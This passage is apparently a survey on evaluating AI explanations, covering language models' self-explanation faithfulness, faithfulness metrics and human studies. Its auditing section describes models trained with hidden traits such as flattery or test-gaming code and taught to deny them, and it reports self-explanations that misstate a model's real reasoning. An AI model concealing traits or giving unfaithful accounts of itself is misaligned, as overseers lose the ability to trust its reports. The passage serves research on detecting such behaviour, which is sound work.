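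Explanations from all 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, helped the predictors. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw the models' written reasoning instead. But the gain varied greatly by subject, from an average of 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve. The men died in both versions, though anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would again choose to stay on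 course.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this affected their results for two models. Given how often its answers varied, Qwen3-32B could have reached a gain of at most 78%, but it reached 36%. For Gemma 3 the figures were 91% and 35%. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

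### Does a model know something about itself?

A self-explanation could help a predictor even if it contains no special knowledge of the model's workings, since any sensible account of heart disease might also help. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

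Researchers who compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations from other models conclude that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. A model's own explanation consistently provided a larger gain, but the other model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of it. The other model's explanation also reflected its own approach to the question. A model might describe its own tendencies a little better than another model could, even if it observes nothing about its internal state.

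In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a test that was fairer to the outsider. They began with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 was asked to explain a program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such cases, each with experiments showing which edits changed the behaviour.

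They then trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access. This suggests that an outsider with enough examples of a model's behaviour can do as well as the model itself. It doesn't strictly contradict the earlier result, which came from free-form explanations by larger models.

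Training made both larger and smaller versions of the Qwen model much better at predicting the effects of edits, including edits that removed planted hints, which the training had not covered. This is encouraging because an earlier method by Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. After training, the models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

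Training models to write better explanations was less successful. On new cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also found ordinary conversations, without planted hints, in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what had caused its answer.

### Finding a trait that someone planted

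Researchers can test tools that examine a language model's internals by training a model to have a hidden trait, then checking whether the tools help investigators find it. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Such contests are hard to repeat, because the teams know the answer afterwards.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 traits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the trait. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's trait. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

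With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which needed no access to the network's internals, raised this to 58.0% by generating many pieces of text for the model to continue and showing the agent the results. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. A tool that changed the activations to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the model then generated confessions to faults it didn't have.

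Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8 by revealing patterns labelled with AI governance and criticism of government. Two of the tools that needed only the model's text did better, with 15 successes each. A tool can also surface the right evidence without improving the audit. In another case, the autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which pointed towards the planted trait of writing code that only passed the specific tests, but the agent kept asking general questions and missed it.

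Results also depended heavily on how researchers planted the trait. When models had learned the trait from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40% to 47%. For models with the stronger training, the same tools made the agent slightly worse than chat alone. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that the training method strongly affects how well interpretability tools work on a planted trait. Success on traits planted one way may therefore be weak evidence that a tool will work on traits that arise another way.

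The benchmark measures discovery better than reliability. All 56 models had a planted trait, and the agent faced no penalty for wrong guesses, so the results don't show how often the agent would report a trait in a model that had none.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools on the behaviour they had found in ordinary conversations: a sparse autoencoder and two language models trained to describe activations or answer questions about them. Claude Opus 4.8 had to judge whether an edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and it did not change after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the tools were used.

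This is probably because planted traits are unusually visible. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it. But in the case of the misread function, the cause was already in the prompt. In cases like this, the tools usually described both the parameter names and the error, but not the link between them. The tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

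Defenders of these tools reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of a puzzling behaviour from a description of it in each of four published cases where such a tool had suggested the cause. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

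The experiment also excluded tools that intervene on the network, because intervening would come close to running the edit itself. Some effects may be impossible to predict without intervening. Anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model again doesn't need a prediction. Developers use explanation tools mainly when they can't run such an experiment, for example to find out whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. The tools' failure in this experiment, where the answers could be checked, is a reason to be cautious about their results in such cases.

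## What do faithfulness scores measure?

Researchers can seldom plant a trait or a shortcut in the models that people use, so they usually have no right answer to compare an explanation with. Instead they calculate a faithfulness score, which estimates how accurately the explanation reflects the model. *Unifying VXAI* collected evaluation methods from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Faithfulness was the most common target: 18 groups address it directly and three more do so in part. Other groups measure how short an explanation is, how plausible it looks, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Few of the methods come with a threshold for a good result. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, looked for such thresholds in 15 earlier surveys and found none.

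### The main scores

Most faithfulness scores change part of the input and record what happens to the output. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for x, and keep that class fixed when the input changes. If an explanation names a set of features R, write x_R for the input with only those features left and x_∖R for the input without them. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues introduced two scores as part of a benchmark called ERASER:

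$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the model's output falls little when only the named features are kept, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the output falls a lot when those features are removed.

Infidelity applies to attributions φ. It treats them as a prediction of how far the output falls when someone subtracts a random change I from the input, and averages the squared error:

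$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Deletion and insertion curves use only the order of the features. Deletion removes them one after another, starting with the most important, and insertion adds them in the same order to an empty or blurred input. If S_k is the set of the top k out of d features, the areas under the curves are

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{\setminus S_k}),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}f(x_{S_k})$$

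A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deletes the top-ranked features from every example, trains a new model f′ on the remaining features, and measures the loss in accuracy, acc(f) − acc(f′). A large loss counts in favour of the explanation method.

The same explanation can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Suppose a text contains the words A and B, and the explanation is "A". The model outputs 1 for the full text and 0 for a text with neither word.

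| Model | Output with A only | Output with B only | Sufficiency of "A" | Comprehensiveness of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| Both words are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

In the first model, A is enough for the output but not necessary, and in the second it is necessary but not enough. An explanation that names only A doesn't let a reader tell these cases apart. Naming both words gets perfect scores on both measures for both models, so even perfect scores don't show whether one word is enough or the model needs both.

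Infidelity depends on which changes to the input the evaluator tries. In the first model, removing one word at a time never changes the output, so if the evaluator tries only those removals, the attribution with the lowest infidelity gives both words zero. If the evaluator also tries removing both words at once, and uses all three removals equally often, the best attribution gives each word one third.

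The ranking with the largest area under the insertion curve can miss the best set of features of a given size. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that this ranking identifies the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition fails if one word alone raises the output to 0.6, while two others raise it to 1 but only together. The best single word is then not in the best pair, so no ranking can identify both.

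### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting most of the words in a review creates the kind of unfamiliar input that Hooker and Mentch warned about. The output may fall for that reason even if the model did not rely on the deleted words.

The result can therefore depend on what replaces the missing words. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) give the example of "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the explanation. The model gives the full text a 0.78 probability of being a positive review, and an empty text 0.50. Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, which preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the difference. Replacing them with words from other reviews lowers it to 0.61, which preserves 39%. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the same two methods had the best deletion scores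 whatever the replacement, but which of them came first depended on the replacement.

ROAR addresses the problem by training a new model on the reduced inputs, but its score, like LOCO's, then concerns a different model from the one being explained. If the original model relies on feature A and ignores B, an exact copy, the new model could use B once A is removed, and an explanation that correctly identified A would look wrong. ROAR also can't score the explanation of a single output.

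Later methods try to avoid this. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that the developers of one such method, ROAD, found that the shape of a deleted region can reveal the class. ROAD fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining the model. Another method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model to handle altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests whether an explanation would be faithful to a model that had learned to handle such inputs, whereas an auditor wants to know whether it is faithful to the model in use.

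Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and compare each explanation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. In the film example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of the random sets when the other words were deleted and 68% when they were replaced. They repeated this for seven language models on four English tasks, and took an average win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For explanations based on attention, switching between deletion and replacement changed the conclusion in 5 of 28 cases. The gap was largest when Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, with a win rate of 86% for deletion and 43% for replacement.

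In 18 of 56 deletion tests, which also included gradient-based explanations, the explanations did worse than random words. Most of these were only slightly worse, with 16 of the 18 win rates between 40% and 50%.

The comparison is most useful for showing when a high raw score means little. Basu and Chakraborty also scored the individual steps of language models' written reasoning. Comprehensiveness and the random comparison led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, comprehensiveness was high but removing random text did similar damage.

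### Testing the scores themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed psychologists' checks for whether a test gives consistent results. They scored four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the model, using one image classifier and 10,000 small photographs.

They first checked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

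$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 means it is random. Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and most were far lower. The method with the best average score may therefore not give the best explanation of a new image.

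The order of deletion also mattered. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced pixels with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they used random colours. They then deleted the least important pixels first, which should lower the output only slightly if the method is good. In this test, the edge detector was among the best methods and gradient times input was the worst. An edge detector gives low importance to large areas of a single colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information.

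Some of this disagreement is expected. Deleting the least important pixels first tests whether the remaining pixels are enough, much as sufficiency does, while deleting the most important first is closer to comprehensiveness. The edge detector's success is a more serious problem, because its output can't depend on the model. The study covers only one classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as showing that scores can be unreliable, not as an estimate of how often they are.

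### Higher scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised ERASER scores without changing any explanation. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words, or lacked them. They used the original model's output for complete texts, but set the predicted class's probability to 1 for the highlighted words alone and to 0 for the text without them. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose sharply, though predictions for the complete reviews stayed the same.

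| Highlighted words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words scored higher than LIME's explanations of the original model. Although the combined system is a different model, and its output does change sharply without the highlighted words, it differs from the original only on cut-up texts that no user would submit. The score therefore depends heavily on behaviour that nobody wants explained.

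Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which scores the highlighted words with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. Its developers wanted to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encodings that still got the best possible score.

A method can also get a high score because it does the same calculation as the score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that the Value Zeroing method should in theory do best on deletion and insertion tests of the predicted probability, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing features. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings that maximise the insertion area. Training for this score makes sense if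 it is what the user cares about, and the rankings also did well on some other measures, but the training doesn't help establish that the insertion area is the right thing to care about. Haufe and colleagues point out that developers can also make their own method look especially faithful by choosing the score that favours it.

### Why scores rank explanations differently

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break a score for an explanation e into three choices:

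$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

The distribution ν determines which changed inputs to compare with the original. The assessment rule ℓ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison, and the aggregation rule 𝒜 combines the results. The paper calls this formula the faithfulness functional and rewrites eight scores in this form, reversing the sign of those for which lower is better. Four of them appear here, with x′ for the changed input.

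| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | x′ = x − I, for random changes I | −(f(x) − f(x′) − φᵀI)² | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | x′ is x without the named features | f(x) − f(x′) | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | x′ is x with only the named features | f(x′) − f(x) | Single comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | x′ is x with a random set of features replaced | The fall in output, paired with the summed attributions of the replaced features | Correlation |

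ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues then prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give its best score to a different explanation of the same output. In their example, the output is 20 when all four features are switched on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing everything by 20 would turn the outputs into probabilities. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

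| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation predicts every single-feature change exactly. But features 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the other two, so the output is 1 when only they are kept. The model is fairly ordinary in that switching on a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

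Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about faithfulness scores mainly because a list of features or numbers doesn't determine what it asserts about the model's behaviour, rather than because they have rival ideas of faithfulness or measure the same quantity with different errors. Under all eight scores, an explanation is faithful if what it asserts about that behaviour is correct. But an explanation that lists the word "A" could mean that the output depends on "A" or that "A" is enough to produce it. They think the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete until the setting in which people use the explanation determines which claim it makes.

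This is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which clearly test different claims. It is less convincing for deleting words versus replacing them, which may just be two imperfect tests of the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues accept that changing the reference used for removing features could change either the claim being tested or only how it is tested, depending on the setting.

### The principal reasons for refusing credit

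Their main example is the adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. These requirements rule out explanations that are plausible but untrue of the model. A US regulator withdrew its guidance on notices for complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirements still apply.

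In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in the notice. They group related features into factors, such as credit history, and use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Here the score s is the log-odds of default, so a higher value is worse for the applicant.

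Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest value of

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D\sim\kappa}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x_{\setminus D}),\;\frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr)$$

N is the set of k factors named in the notice, D is a randomly chosen group of factors, and x_∖D is the application with the factors in D set to the reference applicant's values. The distribution κ uses the same weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values. A notice scores well if resetting more of its factors tends to lower the risk score further. With the score written this way, we can examine the choices in the procedure one by one.

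One choice is which reference applicant to compare the refused applicant with. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, although their own illustration uses a more favourable profile. The official interpretation gives some support, because one of its two example methods compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. But the other uses the average of all applicants, so the law doesn't require a reference near the threshold.

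The law gives even less guidance on factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5, respectively.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
|---|---|---|
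| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gave two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had a wrong figure for credit use, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one would then leave the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero. The two cases correspond to the two earlier models with words A and B. The regulation exempts lenders from explaining how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing reasons. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who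 uses Shapley values for these notices still has to justify dividing joint effects in this way. They leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work.

### Many scores or one criterion per purpose?

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first learn what people need from an explanation, then formally define a correct explanation for that purpose, design a method to meet that definition, and check the method with proofs and benchmarks that have known answers. Researchers would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after these steps.

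Haufe and colleagues think scores based on removing features can't play this role. Removing a suppressor makes the model predict worse, so an explanation that highlights it scores as faithful. That score is useful to an auditor of the model, but not to Dr Jill, who is looking for a marker of the disease. Shanklin and colleagues' framework can't capture her problem, because its assessments use only the model's outputs.

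Haufe and colleagues are right that a faithfulness score means little until someone has specified what the explanation is supposed to establish. But naming a purpose may not be enough to settle on a single criterion. The credit notices, for example, are meant to discourage discrimination, teach applicants how to improve, and help them find errors, and these aims can favour giving different reasons. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a formal definition captures what people need, and they recommend seeking agreement among people from different disciplines.

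Tomsett and colleagues and *Unifying VXAI* both recommend using several scores until such definitions exist. This is good advice when the scores test the same claim in different ways, such as by deletion and by replacement. Combining scores that test different claims is less helpful. For example, averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness would give the explanation "A" half the maximum score for both two-word models, hiding that A is sufficient in one and necessary in the other.

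## Do more accurate explanations help people understand a model?

A faithfulness score compares an explanation with a model and leaves out the person who has to read it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a score, such as the area under a deletion curve.
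- Human-grounded evaluation has people, usually not experts, do a simplified task with the help of explanations.
- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do real work, such as diagnosing patients.

Tests without people cost little to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate for kinds of explanation that have already been validated in tests with people.

A common human-grounded test is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. The idea is that someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Mayne and colleagues' test of self-explanations was similar, but language models made the predictions.

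Few researchers test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted 128 (0.7%) that did so. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and their list of phrases left out "user study". They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five involved real users. Some of the tests they found were very weak because they only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

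### An experiment with controlled errors

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the accuracy of explanations. They generated line graphs of 200 points that moved up and down at random, then added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to a stretch of 30 points. Each of 200 participants saw graphs with a heatmap marking the part an AI had supposedly relied on, and predicted whether the AI would answer A or B. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then did 20 test graphs without it.

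The study used no real AI. The researchers chose the answer when they generated each graph, so they knew which part the heatmap should mark. The random part of the graph had peaks and valleys of similar size, which made the added peak or valley hard to find without help. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether the answer was A or B, so participants could not get the answer from it alone.

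Baer and colleagues showed one group a heatmap that marked the right stretch of the graph. For the other groups, they shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
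| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues therefore could not establish a loss, nor could they rule out one of more than 10 points (two extra mistakes in 20), the margin they had chosen in advance. Accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, which was statistically significant. It fell by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%, and they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more.

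These results fit a steady decline to chance just as well as they fit the threshold that Baer and colleagues infer, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. The two earlier drops were about the same size, and the 70% group was only 4.4 points above guessing, so its scores could not fall much further. The results are not evidence that people can tolerate small errors in an explanation.

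With fully correct heatmaps, some participants did very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 0.75. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI at all. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the less accurate ones were merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

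Some participants predicted well without being able to say what pattern the AI used. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right. When asked for the pattern, 12 of them named the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 gave no pattern. Those who didn't name the rule may have learned to use the heatmap without working it out, or they may have found it hard to put into words. Other participants named the right rule but predicted less well. At 85% correctness, 17 people named it, but only 8 of them got 16 or more graphs right.

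Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they understood the model. In the fully correct group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but the correlations were mostly near zero otherwise. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reported a similar result from an earlier test with 50 people. Participants used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

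The experiment used one simple rule and one kind of data. It measured correctness as overlap with a known region, whereas researchers usually report deletion and insertion scores. A score of 0.85 on either of those does not mean that a method is "85% correct" in the experiment's sense. Real attribution methods may also make errors other than a sideways shift.

### Why earlier studies found so little connection

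Earlier studies compared existing explanation methods and checked whether those with better scores helped people more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people for forward simulation with image classifiers. Participants saw explanations only while learning, not during the test, because otherwise a method that just encoded the classifier's answer in its heatmap would have got a perfect score. One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, one sorted leaves into two plant families, and one often confused two kinds of fox. The table shows how often participants predicted the classifier's output, averaged over three rounds of testing.

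| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

GradCAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, plain gradients and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier used, but not what about that part mattered. The location is enough when the classifier relies on snow, but not when it relies on the shape of the ears, because both foxes have ears. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and if anything slightly less.

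In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people, most with little or no experience of saliency maps, to estimate a classifier's accuracy on various classes of image. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion. But people who saw GradCAM maps made the best estimates, with an average error of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in their estimates.

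In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled images correctly. The accuracy of their judgements had little relation to how well the heatmaps overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects (correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22). Baer and colleagues correctly cite this as a weak link between scores and human performance, but the scores did not measure faithfulness. For example, if a classifier identifies a wolf by the snow around it, an accurate heatmap will highlight the snow and miss the box around the wolf.

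None of these studies could isolate the effect of correctness. GradCAM produces smooth patches and Guided Backpropagation produces fine outlines, so one may help people more just because it is easier to read. The differences in scores between methods were often small. People can also recognise many objects without any explanation, so it is hard to know what they learned from one. The results are a good reason not to choose a method by its score alone, but they don't show whether people would benefit from a more accurate version of the same heatmap. Baer and colleagues' experiment suggests that they would, at least when the errors are large.

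### Understanding, trust, reliance and joint performance

People often use explanations to decide whether to follow a model's advice. Explanations can have different effects on how well people can predict the model (understanding), how they feel about it (trust), how often they follow it (reliance), and how often the final decision is right (joint performance).

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that joint performance can improve because people follow correct advice more often or because they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Suppose doctors accept or reject a model's yes-or-no diagnoses, and the model is right in 80% of cases. One explanation makes the doctors more likely to accept all diagnoses, while another helps them spot the wrong ones.

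| | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Joint accuracy, model right 80% of the time | Joint accuracy, model right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 74% | 65% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Informative explanation | 85% | 40% | 80% | 72.5% |

If a study reported only joint accuracy on typical cases, the two explanations would score the same. But the persuasive one makes doctors more likely to accept each of the model's mistakes, and it doesn't help with unusual patients like Jack if the model is right about them only half the time.

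Nguyen and colleagues saw over-reliance of this kind. Some of their images contained tiny changes designed to make the classifier fail. Most participants could not identify dog breeds, and when the altered images showed dogs, any explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label. Participants caught the most mistakes on these images when they saw only the classifier's confidence score. The heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body without picking out the feature that distinguishes the breed.

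Explanations by training examples had mixed effects in the same study. Across ordinary and altered images of all kinds of objects, participants who saw the three most similar training images judged 76.1% of labels correctly, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence score. For dogs, participants who saw the similar images did worse, judging 57.2% correctly compared with 61.7%. Similar images help people who can tell a bee-eater from a lorikeet, but they can mislead people who can't tell two dog breeds apart.

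The wording of an explanation can also affect reliance without improving decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions on two prediction tasks. The condition affected how often participants followed the AI (p = 0.03) but had no significant effect on how often they were right (p = 0.44).

Other experiments have found that explanations reduce over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes one in which causal explanations helped participants recognise that the AI was wrong. When the advice was right but its explanation was flawed, most participants tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the advice. This may do little harm to the decision, but it leaves them with a false idea of how the system works.

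The results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether they get an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations written by a language model gave the best results on logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, but not on visual puzzles. A reader can follow a written argument step by step and notice a gap, but someone who sees a surprising heatmap usually can't tell whether the heatmap or the model is wrong.

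### What decision studies find on average

If people given a model's advice with explanations do better than people given neither, the advice alone may be responsible. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, combined studies of classification tasks and found that people did better with explained advice, but that the explanations were not the main cause. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites another meta-analysis, which found that explanations added no benefit over predictions alone. A newer meta-analysis by Haag (2026), with 4,589 participants, compares people who had explained advice with people who had no help, so any gain it measures includes the value of the advice.

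An average effect near zero can include benefits in some settings and harm in others. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps sometimes helped but often had no effect or made performance worse. Benefits were more common when the task was about the AI than when it was about the image. Explanations may therefore be more useful to an auditor studying a model than to a doctor studying an X-ray.

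Studies of doctors show a similar pattern. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that AI advice raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on patients with and without melanoma) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy significantly further (p = 0.34), although the clinicians' trust and confidence rose. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. The last increase was not significant.

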